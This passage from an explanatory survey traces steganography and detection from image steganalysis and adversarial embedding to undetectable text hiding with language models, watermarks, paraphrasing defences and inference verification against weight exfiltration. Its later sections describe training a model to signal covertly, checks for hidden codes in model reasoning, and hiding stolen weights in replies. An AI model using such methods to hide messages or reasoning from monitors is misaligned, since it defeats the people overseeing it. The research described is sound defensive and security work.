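Moving the threshold would not have solved the warden's problem, because these errors are already calculated at the best threshold for each set of test images. Changing the image size causes a milder version of the same problem. In *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images*, a Yedroudj-Net trained on images 512 pixels wide was three to four points less accurate on smaller and larger images than networks trained on those sizes, and a new threshold did not help.

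Processing mattered even more than the camera. Most camera sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two, a step called demosaicking. Giboulot and colleagues used the same Canon photographs and changed only the demosaicking method. A detector trained on images from the simplest method had an error of 0.1% on such images and 49.5% on images from a slightly more elaborate one. Training on images from the second method reduced the error on them to 1.5%. Training on a mix of processing methods gave an error of 5.3%.

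Hiding a message in a photograph makes changes that resemble noise, so a detector has to learn how noise behaves in photographs without hidden messages. In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) explain why processing alters that behaviour. When the sensor captures an image, the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbours. Denoising then makes neighbouring noise values more alike, while sharpening pushes them in opposite directions, so a pattern that would be suspicious in a denoised photograph may be normal in a sharpened one.

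### The ALASKA contests

*The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge* (Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas, 2019) describes a contest its organisers designed around the constraints a forensic investigator faces. It ran from September 2018 to March 2019. Entrants could train on 50,000 covers and 50,000 stego images, but the test images varied much more than those in BOSS. *Modern Steganalysis* lists four hiding schemes, JPEG qualities from 60 to 100, several image sizes and random combinations of resizing, sharpening and denoising. The organisers adjusted the payload to image size according to the square root law.

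Entrants ranked the images from most to least suspicious instead of labelling each one. The organisers scored each ranking by the share of stego images it missed at the threshold that flagged 5% of covers.

A team from Binghamton University won by a wide margin. According to *Breaking ALASKA*, the team trained separate SRNet detectors for each JPEG quality from 60 to 98, which was possible because the quality setting can be read from the file. For qualities 99 and 100, it invented a different test. At these settings, compression disturbs an image so little that decompressing a cover gives pixel values close to whole numbers. Hiding a message spreads those values out.

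The table combines the organisers' final results, from ALASKA (2019), with the scores on the team's own test images, from the slides for *Breaking ALASKA*.

| Entrant and test images | Misses at 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching half the stego images | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, own test images | 18.6% | 0.09% | 11.5% |
| Winner, contest images | 25.2% | 0.71% | 14.5% |
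| Runner-up, contest images | 51.6% | 5.86% | 25.2% |

The winner's detection error was only about a quarter higher on the contest images than on its own images. But when set to catch half of the stego images, it raised nearly eight times as many false alarms. Among a million innocent images, that would be about 7,100 false alarms instead of 900. Most of this loss would not show up in a test that reported only detection error.

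The slides link the difference to 400 contest images that had been JPEG-compressed twice. Much the same had happened in BOSS, whose organisers added test images from a camera absent from the training set. Detection dropped sharply on those images, and Giboulot and colleagues point out that they had also been compressed twice. In both contests, a common processing step that the entrants had not prepared for weakened the detectors.

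A second contest, ALASKA II, ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. It used about 80,000 images from 479 sensors. Luo and colleagues report that entrants succeeded with networks first trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and that these networks outperformed SRNet. Training on a task unrelated to hiding therefore helped with steganalysis.

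The results raised hopes that modern networks had overcome cover-source mismatch. Giboulot and colleagues ran their 2022 experiments to test this, and the 49.5% error came from one of these newer networks. The networks performed well on varied images when their training data included that variety, but were still unreliable on images processed in ways the training data did not include.

### Estimating the source from the suspect images

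An investigator with a seized computer may have hundreds of suspect photographs from one camera, but no labels showing which are innocent. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) called using such images in training an "exotic" school of thought. Abecidan and colleagues developed the idea into a method called TADA.

TADA starts with raw photographs from a public collection. It applies an adjustable filter, compresses the results with the suspect images' settings, and adjusts the filter until the noise statistics match those of the suspect images. The warden then hides messages in some of the resulting photographs to get labelled examples for training a detector.

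Messages in the suspect images could distort the comparison. To limit this, TADA ignores the parts of an image that the hiding program would be likely to change. The researchers assumed that the warden knew the hiding program and the payload, so that any loss of accuracy would come from the processing alone.

They tested the method on photographs from three Flickr users, whose editing habits they did not know. Each user had posted thousands of pictures from a single camera, and TADA had 500 unlabelled images from each. The table gives the detection errors. The TADA figures are for the case where half of the suspect images carried messages.

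| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own photographs, with labels | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Public photographs with matching compression | 38% | 33% | 46% |
| Mix of eight processing methods | 15% | 10% | 37% |
| Closest of the eight methods for each image | 28% | 3% | 36% |
| TADA | 9% | 10% | 27% |

The eight processing methods came from *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022), which describes a procedure for picking a small set of sources meant to represent many others. Choosing the closest of the eight worked perfectly for the Nikon user but badly for the other two users. TADA was more consistent, and its results changed by only a few points when all or none of the suspect images carried messages.

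Its error on the Canon photographs was still 26 points higher than it would have been with labelled images from the same user. A single filter cannot imitate every editing step, and Abecidan and colleagues say it misses resizing and strongly non-linear operations, for example. TADA also uses one fixed demosaicking method, because earlier research had found that demosaicking was not the main cause of mismatch. In the 2022 experiments, however, changing only the demosaicking reduced a detector to guessing. The test used only three users and a simple detector, so it cannot show how common cases like the Canon are.

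### Changing the image until a detector passes it

Everything so far concerns a warden who lacks information about innocent images. From 2018, hiders also began to exploit information about the warden's detector.

An adversarial example is an image with tiny changes chosen to make a neural network misclassify it. A hider who made such changes to a finished stego image could destroy the message. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to make the changes that carry the message also mislead the detector.

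Their program starts with the penalties that J-UNIWARD assigns to changing each JPEG coefficient. It divides the coefficients at random into two groups and hides part of the message in the first group normally. For each coefficient in the second group, it then uses the detector's gradient, which measures how the detector's output responds to a small change in each input, to calculate whether raising or lowering the coefficient would make the output more like that for a cover. The program lowers the penalty for changes in that direction, raises it for changes in the other, and hides the rest of the message in the second group. The recipient reads the message as usual.

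*CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (Shi, Tondi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that halves the cost in the helpful direction and doubles it in the other. The grass pixel in the earlier example, with a cost of 1, had about a 21% chance of going up and the same chance of going down. After the adjustment, it moves in the helpful direction about 35% of the time and in the other about 8%. The total chance of a change stays almost the same, but the pixel now carries about 1.28 bits instead of 1.41 because its direction is more predictable, so the hider has to make more changes elsewhere to send the same message.

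Tang and colleagues therefore adjust as few coefficients as possible. The program starts with the second group empty and enlarges it step by step until the detector classifies the image as a cover. Some stego images pass without any adjustment. Stopping early also reduces the risk of fitting the image so closely to one detector that other detectors flag it.

The experiments targeted a JPEG version of Xu-Net trained on several hundred thousand images. The program stops only when this detector classifies the image as a cover, so the detector misses every stego image for which the search succeeds. It still flags covers as often as before. If it flagged 10% of covers and missed all stego images, its detection error would be 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

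Tang and colleagues also tried detectors that the program had not targeted. Detectors with hand-designed measurements did worse on the adversarial images than on ordinary J-UNIWARD images, even though the adversarial images contained more changes. The hider had therefore exploited more than a weakness peculiar to one network. One possible reason is that a well-trained network measures many of the same properties as other detectors, so changes that evade it also preserve some of the properties the others measure.

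The warden would naturally respond by running the hider's program himself and retraining his detector on the output. Shi and colleagues report that retraining made the attack less effective, but Tang and colleagues found that adversarial embedding still weakened detectors with adversarial images in their training data.

Hiders can then target the retrained detector. In *Enhancing JPEG Steganography using Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Mo, Song and colleagues (2019) updated the costs repeatedly against a series of networks and reported promising results against SRNet and two detectors with hand-designed features. Passing a series of different detectors is harder than passing one, because the image has to look normal in more respects. According to Luo and colleagues, hiding methods that set costs with neural networks had overtaken those with hand-set costs by 2024.

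### When each side anticipates the other

To study where the cycle of attack and retraining would end, Shi and colleagues treated it as a game. Without seeing the other's choice, the hider chooses what share of the image to adjust, and the warden chooses what share to assume when he trains his detector. In the original method, a fixed procedure determined this share, so a warden who knew the procedure could work out the share himself. He loses that advantage when the hider can choose the share freely.

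The hider wants as many misses as possible, while the warden wants to minimise the average of misses and false alarms. But once the warden has trained his detector, its false-alarm rate depends only on covers, which the hider does not alter, so more misses always mean a higher detection error. Shi and colleagues proved that the game can be solved as a zero-sum game, in which the hider's gain equals the warden's loss.

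A small example with invented detection errors shows how such a game settles:

| Hider's choice | Detector trained for light adjustment | Detector trained for heavy adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Light adjustment | 20% | 30% |
| Heavy adjustment | 40% | 10% |

If the hider always adjusts lightly, the warden trains for that and has an error of 20%. If she always adjusts heavily, he can cut his error to 10%. She does better by choosing at random, adjusting lightly three times in four. Because the warden doesn't know which she chose, a detector trained for either kind of adjustment then has an average error of 25%, five points more than if she always adjusted lightly. He can hold her to 25% by using each detector half the time. Neither side can then gain by changing its plan, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

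Shi and colleagues applied the approach to S-UNIWARD and Xu-Net. They found that the hider has to compromise, because adjusting more of the image misleads the detector more but also makes the adjustment easier to detect. They also found that the warden does better by training a single detector on a mixture of adjustment levels, in the proportions that the hider would use at equilibrium, than by preparing for one level.

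The same reasoning applies to content-adaptive hiding in general. Shi and colleagues cite work by Schöttle and others showing that a hider who always uses the safest-looking places can be less secure than one who chooses places at random, if the warden can work out where those places are. In a simple model, Schöttle and others found the best compromise for a hider who expects the warden to look there. But such solutions cover only the options in the model, so they no longer apply if the hider has a new kind of embedding or the warden has a new kind of detector.

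### Missing knowledge and missing detecting power

One way to separate the two is to keep the detector's design fixed and change only its training data. In the camera tests, training the same network on Canon instead of Nikon images removed 27.5 points of error, so those points were due to missing knowledge. A larger network trained on the same Nikon photographs might not have removed them. The double-compressed images in ALASKA and the Flickr photographs present the same difficulty.

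All the entrants in ALASKA had the same training material and faced the same images, yet the runner-up missed twice as many stego images as the winner. The gap came from how well the teams designed and trained their detectors, so closing it took skill and computing power but no further information about the hider.

Adversarial embedding involves both. The targeted detector fails at first because it has never seen such images, and retraining the same design removes part of the added error. The rest is harder to classify, as is the 16.8% error on the Canon. A stronger detector might reduce either error, or the stego images might overlap so much with covers that no detector could do much better. Nobody can calculate the total variation distance for real photographs, so researchers can only try better detectors and see whether the error falls.

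The hider can also deliberately worsen the warden's lack of knowledge. Abecidan and colleagues note that steganographers can exploit mismatch to send larger payloads, because a mismatched detector is less sensitive to their changes. A hider can do this by editing her photographs in an unusual way, without access to the warden's detector or a neural network of her own. The warden can respond if he obtains enough photographs with the same editing, but he can learn very little from a single suspect image about what that hider's innocent pictures look like.

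## Language models make undetectable hiding practical, 2019 to 2026

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it generates the next one, and anyone running the model can read those probabilities. If the model also generates the innocent text, the sender knows the cover source exactly and has the accurate sampler that the proofs of 1998 to 2009 required. From 2019, researchers combined language models with data compression techniques, and by 2023 they had programs that hid messages without changing the model's probabilities at all.

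### Letting the message choose the words

Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 1/2 as the next word, and "a" and "my" 1/4 each. Normally a program picks one at random, using those probabilities. The sender instead encrypts her message, which makes its bits look like coin tosses, and uses them to choose the word: 0 means "the", 10 means "a" and 11 means "my". Random bits start with 0 half the time and with 10 or 11 a quarter of the time each, so every word appears exactly as often as it would without a hidden message. The recipient runs the same model on the same prompt, gets the same probabilities, and turns the word back into bits.

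Each word carries ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits on average. This equals the entropy of the choice, which measures how unpredictable it is. No method can average more bits per word without altering the probabilities.

Real probabilities are rarely so convenient. Suppose token A has a probability of 60% and token B 40%. If the sender writes A for 0 and B for 1, each appears half the time. As in the camera example, the KL divergence is about 0.029 bits per token. A warden who only counts the As in 100 such tokens has a detection error of about 16%.

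The divergence is far larger when one token is much more likely than the rest. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of a context where "coli" is almost certain to come next. Suppose its probability is 98%. If a scheme gives "coli" the code 0 and gives every other token a code starting with 1, it writes something other than "coli" half the time, which adds about 0.86 bits of divergence in a single token.

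### Couplings remove the leak

The sender can fix the 60/40 case by sometimes writing token A when the message bit is 1. The table gives the probability of each combination of message bit and token.

| | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Bit 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

She always writes A for a 0. For a 1, she chooses at random, writing B four times in five and A once in five. The warden sees A 60% of the time, as he would without a message. If the recipient sees B, he knows the bit was 1. If he sees A, there is a five in six chance that the bit was 0, and he needs later tokens to determine which it was. On average, he learns 0.61 bits from the token.

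A table like this is a coupling, which is a joint distribution whose row totals match one given distribution and whose column totals match another. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proved that a hiding method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message with the cover text.

The proof takes a few lines. Any hiding method determines the probability of each text given each encrypted message. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the encrypted messages gives a table with a row for each message and a column for each text. Each row automatically adds up to the probability of its message, and each column adds up to the overall probability of its text as a stego text. Perfect security means that the column totals equal the probabilities of the covers, which is the only other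 condition for a coupling.

Not every coupling is useful. Filling the table with 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% also gives the right totals, but the token is then independent of the bit and carries no information. For a message X and a stego text S, the information that gets through is

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S),

where H is entropy. The totals fix the first two terms, so the best coupling is the one with the smallest joint entropy. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but there are fast approximations whose joint entropy is at most one bit too high. They still get the totals exactly right, so a poor approximation costs the sender payload but not secrecy.

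Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built a program, iMEC, that couples each token with a block of 10 to 20 message bits instead of a single bit. A 10-bit block has 1,024 possible values. In the 60/40 case, an efficient coupling assigns 614 of them to A and 409 to B, and splits only the last one between the two. The token then carries 0.970 of a possible 0.971 bits. After each token, both sides update the probabilities of the remaining values, and iMEC moves to the block that is still most uncertain. It stops when almost no uncertainty remains, with fewer than one wrong bit in a million.

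### From Meteor to range coding

Other programs use different methods to achieve the same goal or come close to it. They differ in whether they match the model's probabilities exactly, how much of the entropy they use, and how long they take.

One approach, arithmetic coding, divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible next token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. The encrypted message is a point on the line, and the sender writes the token whose segment contains it. She then divides that segment in the same way to choose the following token, and so on. This hides nearly as many bits as the entropy allows, but computers store the ever smaller segments with limited precision, and rounding distorts the probabilities.

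Meteor, published in 2021, also uses segments, but it treats each token separately and encrypts the message afresh before each one. The recipient learns only the leading binary digits shared by all the points in a segment. In the 60/40 case, B conveys one bit because every point between 0.6 and 1 starts with a 1 in binary, while A conveys nothing because points between 0 and 0.6 can start with either digit. The average is 0.4 bits per token, less than half the entropy. Meteor also cuts off the probabilities at limited precision, so it is not exact either.

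Discop (2023) avoids distortion by using a random number r, between 0 and 1, that both sides derive from their key. To send a 0, the sender writes the token at position r on the line. To send a 1, she moves half the line's length past r, wrapping around to the start if necessary, and writes the token there. Each position is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, so the token probabilities stay exact. In this example, both positions fall on A 20% of the time. The recipient could not tell a 0 from a 1 in those cases, so the sender saves the bit for later, which gives a rate of 0.8 bits per token. Both sides know r, so they both know when this happens. Overlaps are more common when one token dominates, and a slower version of Discop reduces the loss by splitting the choice into a series of two-way choices.

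*SparSamp* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses the overlaps. Suppose the message is 101 and r is 0.15. The eight possible three-bit messages get positions one eighth apart, starting at 0.15 for 000. The position for 101 is 0.775, so the sender writes B. Only 100 and 110 would also have led to B, so three candidates remain. For the next token, the program spaces these three one third apart, starting from a new random number, say 0.5. With the same 60/40 split, 101 is now at 0.833 and again gives B, while the other two give A, so two tokens have identified the message. Because the candidates are evenly spaced, the program can find how many remain with two short calculations, however long the message is.

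Yan and Murawaki's range coding treats the whole message as one integer. A 16-bit message is a number from 0 to 65,535, and each token narrows the range of numbers it could be. A token with a probability of 40% shrinks the range to 40% of its size, so the method wastes almost no capacity. Before each token, a shared random number rotates the message to a new position within the current range, which removes the distortion that whole numbers would otherwise cause.

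Yan and Murawaki compared these methods by hiding 128-bit messages in text from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 1,000 texts per method.

| Method | KL divergence per token (bits) | Payload (bits per token) | Share of entropy used | Speed (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding (2019) | 0.002 | 5.86 | 99.8% | 1,025 |
| Meteor, fast version (2021) | 0.042 | 4.17 | 72% | 950 |
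| iMEC (2022) | 0 | 4.16 | 71% | 27 |
| Discop, fast version (2023) | 0 | 2.31 | 39% | 218 |
| Discop, high-payload version (2023) | 0 | 5.58 | 95% | 44 |
| SparSamp (2025) | 0 | 5.74 | 97% | 1,268 |
| Range coding (2026) | 0 | 5.93 | 100% | 1,555 |

The zeros follow from proofs and assume exact arithmetic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also measured iMEC's divergence and found it no larger than the computer's rounding error, while arithmetic coding and Meteor had divergences many orders of magnitude larger. Their payload results were more favourable to iMEC, which beat arithmetic coding on text, speech and images when it used 20-bit blocks. They used 80-bit messages and restricted GPT-2 to its likelier tokens, whereas Yan and Murawaki allowed the full vocabulary. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) attributes part of iMEC's loss to the approximate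 couplings, each of which can waste up to a bit.

The speed ranking also depends on the model. With Llama-2-7B, a larger model from 2023, SparSamp hid 326 bits per second and range coding hid 146.

Exact hiding had therefore become practical within a few years. Range coding took 11 seconds to hide a 1,024-bit message in about 290 tokens (roughly 200 words) of Llama-2-7B text. At 10 bits per document, the 2002 approach would have had to draw about 100,000 whole documents to send a message of that length.

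These methods are exact only if the random numbers are truly random, which would require a long shared key. In practice, both sides expand a short key into numbers that look random, so the guarantee is computational, as it was for Hopper and colleagues.

### Detectors do no better than guessing

Yan and Murawaki tested range coding and SparSamp against detectors. For each of three language models, they generated 5,000 pairs of texts. One text in each pair carried a message, and the other was an ordinary sample from the same model, cut to the same number of tokens. Every text started from the first ten words of a web page. For detectors, they trained BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa on labelled examples. These are older language models that are good at classifying text.

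Accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 52.6% across the 18 combinations of detector, language model and hiding method. If each test used 1,000 texts, chance alone would typically move the result by about 1.6 points, so random guessing would give a similar spread over 18 tests. Three human readers, who each judged a mix of stego texts and covers, scored between 46.6% and 50.6%.

However, this test could not have exposed one weakness of range coding, which is that the point where the text stops depends on its words. The program stops writing as soon as the message is complete, often in mid-sentence, and the researchers cut the covers to match. Each token multiplies the range of possible messages by the token's probability, so a 128-bit message is complete when the probabilities of all the tokens so far multiply to about 1 in 2^128.

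A warden who has the model can do this multiplication himself. The product reaches that mark at the last token of a stego text, whereas in an ordinary text of the same length it has usually passed the mark earlier or not reached it yet. Yan and Murawaki discount this clue in their security proof because, they argue, the warden lacks the necessary details of the model, but under Kerckhoffs's rule he has everything except the key. The BERT and RoBERTa detectors did not have the model's probabilities, so their failure is weak evidence that a warden who has them would also fail. The sender can remove the clue by letting the model keep writing until it ends the text naturally, as SparSamp does.

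Detectors for text have also received less attention than hiding methods. In their August 2026 survey, Yan and colleagues counted 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods. Only five of the detection methods can be built on a large language model. One gives ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and has it classify a new sentence. Another combines a language model with a database of common-sense facts to find logical inconsistencies in social media posts. Researchers tested most of the 60 on old collections of film reviews or tweets, and the five detectors they most often use to evaluate new hiding methods all date from 2019 or 2020.

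More detectors could help only against methods that don't match the model's probabilities exactly. LLM-Stega (2024), for example, works through an ordinary chat service that does not reveal token probabilities, and hides its message in the choice of keywords. Without the probabilities, its user cannot apply the couplings described above, so a better detector may be able to catch it.

### What can still go wrong

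The recipient receives only the text, which can often be split into tokens in more than one way. If the sender's program wrote "under" and "stand" as two tokens and the recipient's program reads "understand" as one, the recipient's program can't recover the rest of the message. Wang and colleagues left such texts out of their main comparisons and dealt with the problem separately.

A method called SyncPool prevents these errors without changing the probabilities. It groups tokens that could be confused, uses the message only to choose a group, and then uses shared random numbers to pick a token within it. The payload shrinks because the choice within a group carries no message. Yan and colleagues report that the payload drops to zero when SyncPool has to cover the entire vocabulary. Other fixes keep more payload but distort the probabilities or leave occasional errors.

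Differences in hardware cause similar failures, because the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different computers, which changes the token that some random numbers select. If this happens for one random number in 10,000, about 3% of 280-token texts will contain an error. Hosted models may give different probabilities each time, even for the same prompt. These errors garble the message but don't reveal it to the warden.

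Predictable text has little room for hidden messages. When the next word is 98% likely to be "coli", the choice has only about 0.14 bits of entropy, which limits the payload however good the hiding method is. In Yan and Murawaki's tests, payload also fell as the models improved, because larger models predicted the next word with higher confidence. Entropy was about 5.9 bits per token for GPT-2, 4.6 for the larger OPT-1.3B and 3.5 for Llama-2-7B. Speech was even more predictable in Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' tests, with 0.35 bits per audio sample, but at 24,000 samples a second, 30 seconds of speech can hold about 31 kilobytes.

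The most important limit is that stego text is indistinguishable from the model's own writing, not from a person's. Yan and Murawaki express this with the total variation distance:

TV(people, stego) ≤ TV(people, model) + TV(model, stego).

An exact method makes the last term zero but does not change the first. If the TV between human and machine-written letters is 0.8, a warden can tell stego letters from human ones with a 10% error by recognising machine writing. That is enough to catch the prisoners if everyone else writes without a model. But if 1,000 innocent people send text from the same model for every one who hides a message, the test is nearly useless because the warden would flag them all.

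Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical steganalysis may have little value where Cachin's assumptions hold, but they warn that those assumptions are often unrealistic. Ordinary content changes over time and depends on circumstances that no model captures. The assumptions also exclude a warden who rewrites the messages he passes on. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* mentions that a steganography app on the sender's phone could expose her, so a warden may not even need the text.

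### Watermarks that only the key holder can see

A company can use the same mathematics to mark its model's output and recognise it later. Earlier watermarks made certain words more frequent, which changed the writing slightly and let others notice the pattern. Christ, Gunn and Zamir described a watermark without this drawback in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023).

Their program first converts tokens into strings of bits, so every step is a choice between two options. For each choice, it uses a keyed function to compute a random-looking number u between 0 and 1 from a secret key and an earlier, sufficiently unpredictable part of the text. In the 60/40 case, it writes A if u is below 0.6 and B otherwise, so both options appear with the right probability. Without the key, even someone who can query the model as often as they like would have to break the keyed function to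 tell the output from unmarked text.

The key holder recalculates the numbers and adds up a score, counting ln(1/u) for each A and ln(1/(1 − u)) for each B. Text written without the key scores 1 per choice on average. Marked text scores higher because the program writes A only when u is low and B only when u is high. Its average is 1 plus the entropy of the choice in natural units, or 1.67 in the 60/40 case. Over 100 such choices, marked text scores about 167 and unmarked text about 100, give or take about 10 by chance.

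Detection is again harder when the text is predictable. If the two options have probabilities of 98% and 2%, the score rises by only about 0.1 per choice, and the key holder would need about 4,700 choices for an equally clear result.

Christ and Gunn made the mark more resistant to editing in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). An ordinary error-correcting code adds regular patterns that let a recipient repair damage, but a stranger could spot them. Christ and Gunn's codes look random to anyone without the key. The program writes the code into the text using the coupling in the table above, so in the 60/40 case the token matches the code bit 90% of the time. The key holder can correct the mismatches, along with any words later replaced or deleted at random, up to a certain share of the text. The code can also carry a hidden message that survives some damage. Its security depends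 on more specialised assumptions than the existence of one-way functions, such as the difficulty of solving many linear equations when some of the answers are wrong.

With a watermark, the verifier has the key that the warden lacks, so he can recognise text from a far more capable model with a short calculation, without needing the model or the prompt. But this works only if whoever runs the model applies the watermark. Someone with a copy of the model can generate text without it, and the verifier can't use his key to recognise that text.

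## Defences that do not depend on recognising hidden content

If stego texts have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones, a warden cannot tell them apart by studying them more closely. He can still stop a hidden message from getting through, or look for evidence outside the text.

### Altering everything that passes

An active warden can destroy a message without knowing whether there is one. For example, he can replace the last bit of every pixel in every image with a random bit. Honest users notice nothing, but anyone looking for a message in those bits finds only random data. Re-encoding a JPEG file at a different quality has a similar effect, because it rounds the coefficients differently.

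Disturbing the image only slightly doesn't stop the sender. If the warden flips only 10% of the last bits, a sender with a good error-correcting code can still get about 0.53 bits per pixel through. She can also move the message to a part of the image that he is less willing to disturb. Scrambling the last four bits of every pixel would change some brightness values by as much as 15 levels, which would make a clear sky look grainy.

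Text from the exact hiding methods is far more fragile. To decode a token, the recipient needs the model's probabilities at that point, which depend on all the tokens before it. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that changing one token therefore garbles the bits in that token and every later one. A warden who replaces one word near the start of a letter destroys nearly the whole message. Meteor, Discop and SparSamp all have this weakness.

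Qi and colleagues consider a warden such as a social media company or an email provider acting on government orders. It can't freely rewrite messages, because its customers would object and might leave. The researchers therefore assume that the warden can substitute, insert and delete only limited shares of the words, and they designed STEAD to survive that much damage.

STEAD uses a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time instead of writing from left to right. The model chooses the tokens within one step independently, so damage to one does not affect how the recipient reads the others. The sender repeats each piece of the message at several of these positions, and the recipient takes the majority. If the warden has a 10% chance of garbling each position, three copies reduce the error rate to 2.8% and five copies to 0.9%, but the message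 takes up three or five times as much room. The sender and recipient share a different random number for each copy, so the repetition leaves no visible pattern.

The recipient has to correct the errors in each step before starting the next, because the later probabilities depend on the tokens already in place. Inserted and deleted words shift everything after them, so he also searches the neighbouring positions for the token he expects.

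### What paraphrasing removes

A warden who may rewrite the whole text can do more damage than STEAD allows for. Anwar and colleagues tested how much hidden information survives such rewriting. They trained a language model to summarise loan applications and to indicate covertly in each summary whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The model then had to decide from the summary whether to accept the application. In this artificial data set, nationality always determined the right decision, while the financial details alone gave it only about 70% of the time.

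The researchers tried six ways of indicating nationality. With the original summaries, the model always decided correctly. They then had another model paraphrase the summaries, either lightly or with instructions to disrupt every possible hidden signal. The table shows the share of correct decisions after each kind of paraphrase.

| How the summary indicated nationality | Light paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
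|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral or sceptical assessment | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Light paraphrasing reliably removed only the signal in the choice of active or passive voice. Aggressive paraphrasing disrupted all the signals in formatting and wording but barely affected the two in the last rows, which are part of the summary's meaning. A paraphrase that preserves a text's meaning also preserves any message carried by that meaning.

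The aggressive paraphrases also harmed honest content. A language model compared samples of the originals and paraphrases and judged that 12% to 24% of the paraphrases, depending on the signal, had lost or changed information. One turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, and another turned "12 years" into "a decade and a half". In a test on 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal, a separate model correctly rejected 67% of bad applications before aggressive paraphrasing and 59% after it, probably because vaguer wording hid the applicants' financial problems. That drop could be a serious drawback for a bank, since most summaries don't contain a signal to remove.

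Anthropic has also used paraphrasing to test whether a model hides information in its written reasoning. It trains one copy of an earlier version of the model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase. If the reasoning contains a useful code, the first copy should do better. Anwar and colleagues argue that neither outcome settles the question. Equal scores could mean there was no code or that the code survived paraphrasing, and unequal scores could mean paraphrasing removed a code or damaged the content. However, they planted their own six signals through training, and a code that a model develops by itself may be less tidy and easier to destroy.

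### Taking away the sender's random choices

Couplings and the other exact methods use message bits where a language model would normally use random numbers. If the verifier controls the random numbers, the sender can no longer choose them to encode a message. In the earlier 60/40 case, suppose the program writes token A when the random number is below 0.6 and token B otherwise. If the number is 0.3, the honest output is A. If the sender writes B instead, the text is still plausible, but the verifier can show that B is the wrong token.

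*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against an attacker who has taken over the servers that run a company's language model and wants to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The attacker hides the weights piece by piece in ordinary replies to an accomplice. The defence relies on the fact that programs usually generate all their random numbers from one starting value, called a seed. The company logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate trusted server re-runs a random sample of the prompts with their logged seeds.

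Even a small sample can expose repeated tampering. If the company re-runs 1% of replies, a single tampered reply has a 99% chance of escaping, but the company has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one of 300, whether they are among 30,000 replies or 3 billion. The sample must be unpredictable, or the attacker could tamper only with replies outside it. As with the long record of programs in the earlier example, the method is much better at exposing repeated tampering than at stopping a single disastrous act.

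This calculation assumes that a re-run always matches an honest reply and never matches a tampered one. In practice, computers round the results of additions, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling. Rinberg and colleagues found that this leaves about 2% of tokens undetermined even with a fixed seed. If each of these tokens allows two choices, an attacker can hide about 10 bits in a reply of 500 tokens. He might hide more if he found prompts that leave more tokens undetermined. If he could choose the random numbers freely, he could hide about 1,750 bits in a reply of the same length from Llama-2-7B.

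The verifier therefore can't treat every mismatch as proof of tampering. Rinberg and colleagues score each token by how likely it is that honest rounding would have produced it. For one model, about 0.1% of honest tokens still received the most suspicious score possible. If such tokens occurred independently, about 39% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one. The verifier has to combine evidence from many replies, and Rinberg and colleagues found no single best way to combine it, because the attacker may concentrate tampering on one user or spread it over thousands. Ker had reached the same conclusion about pooled steganalysis.

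For this reason, they calculated how many replies the company would have to re-run to include at least 1,000 tampered ones. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte replies sends 500 million replies a day. If 1% of them are tampered, re-running about one reply in 5,000 is enough on average.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the scoring on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest model, they limited the attacker to less than 0.5% of the information he could otherwise have sent, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A one-day theft would then take more than 200 days. This result assumes, among other things, that nobody has tampered with the logs or the trusted server, and that the attacker has no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of replies.

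The verifier needs its own copy of the model, but it can use much less computing power than the generator because the model can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once instead of one after another. Rinberg and colleagues put the difference at three to five times for short texts, so re-running 1% of replies would take between 0.2% and 0.33% of the computing power that the service uses. For customers who do not have the model, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes an alternative called FlashProve, in which the company commits to a model in advance and supplies a cryptographic proof that this model produced each reply. Producing the proof has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

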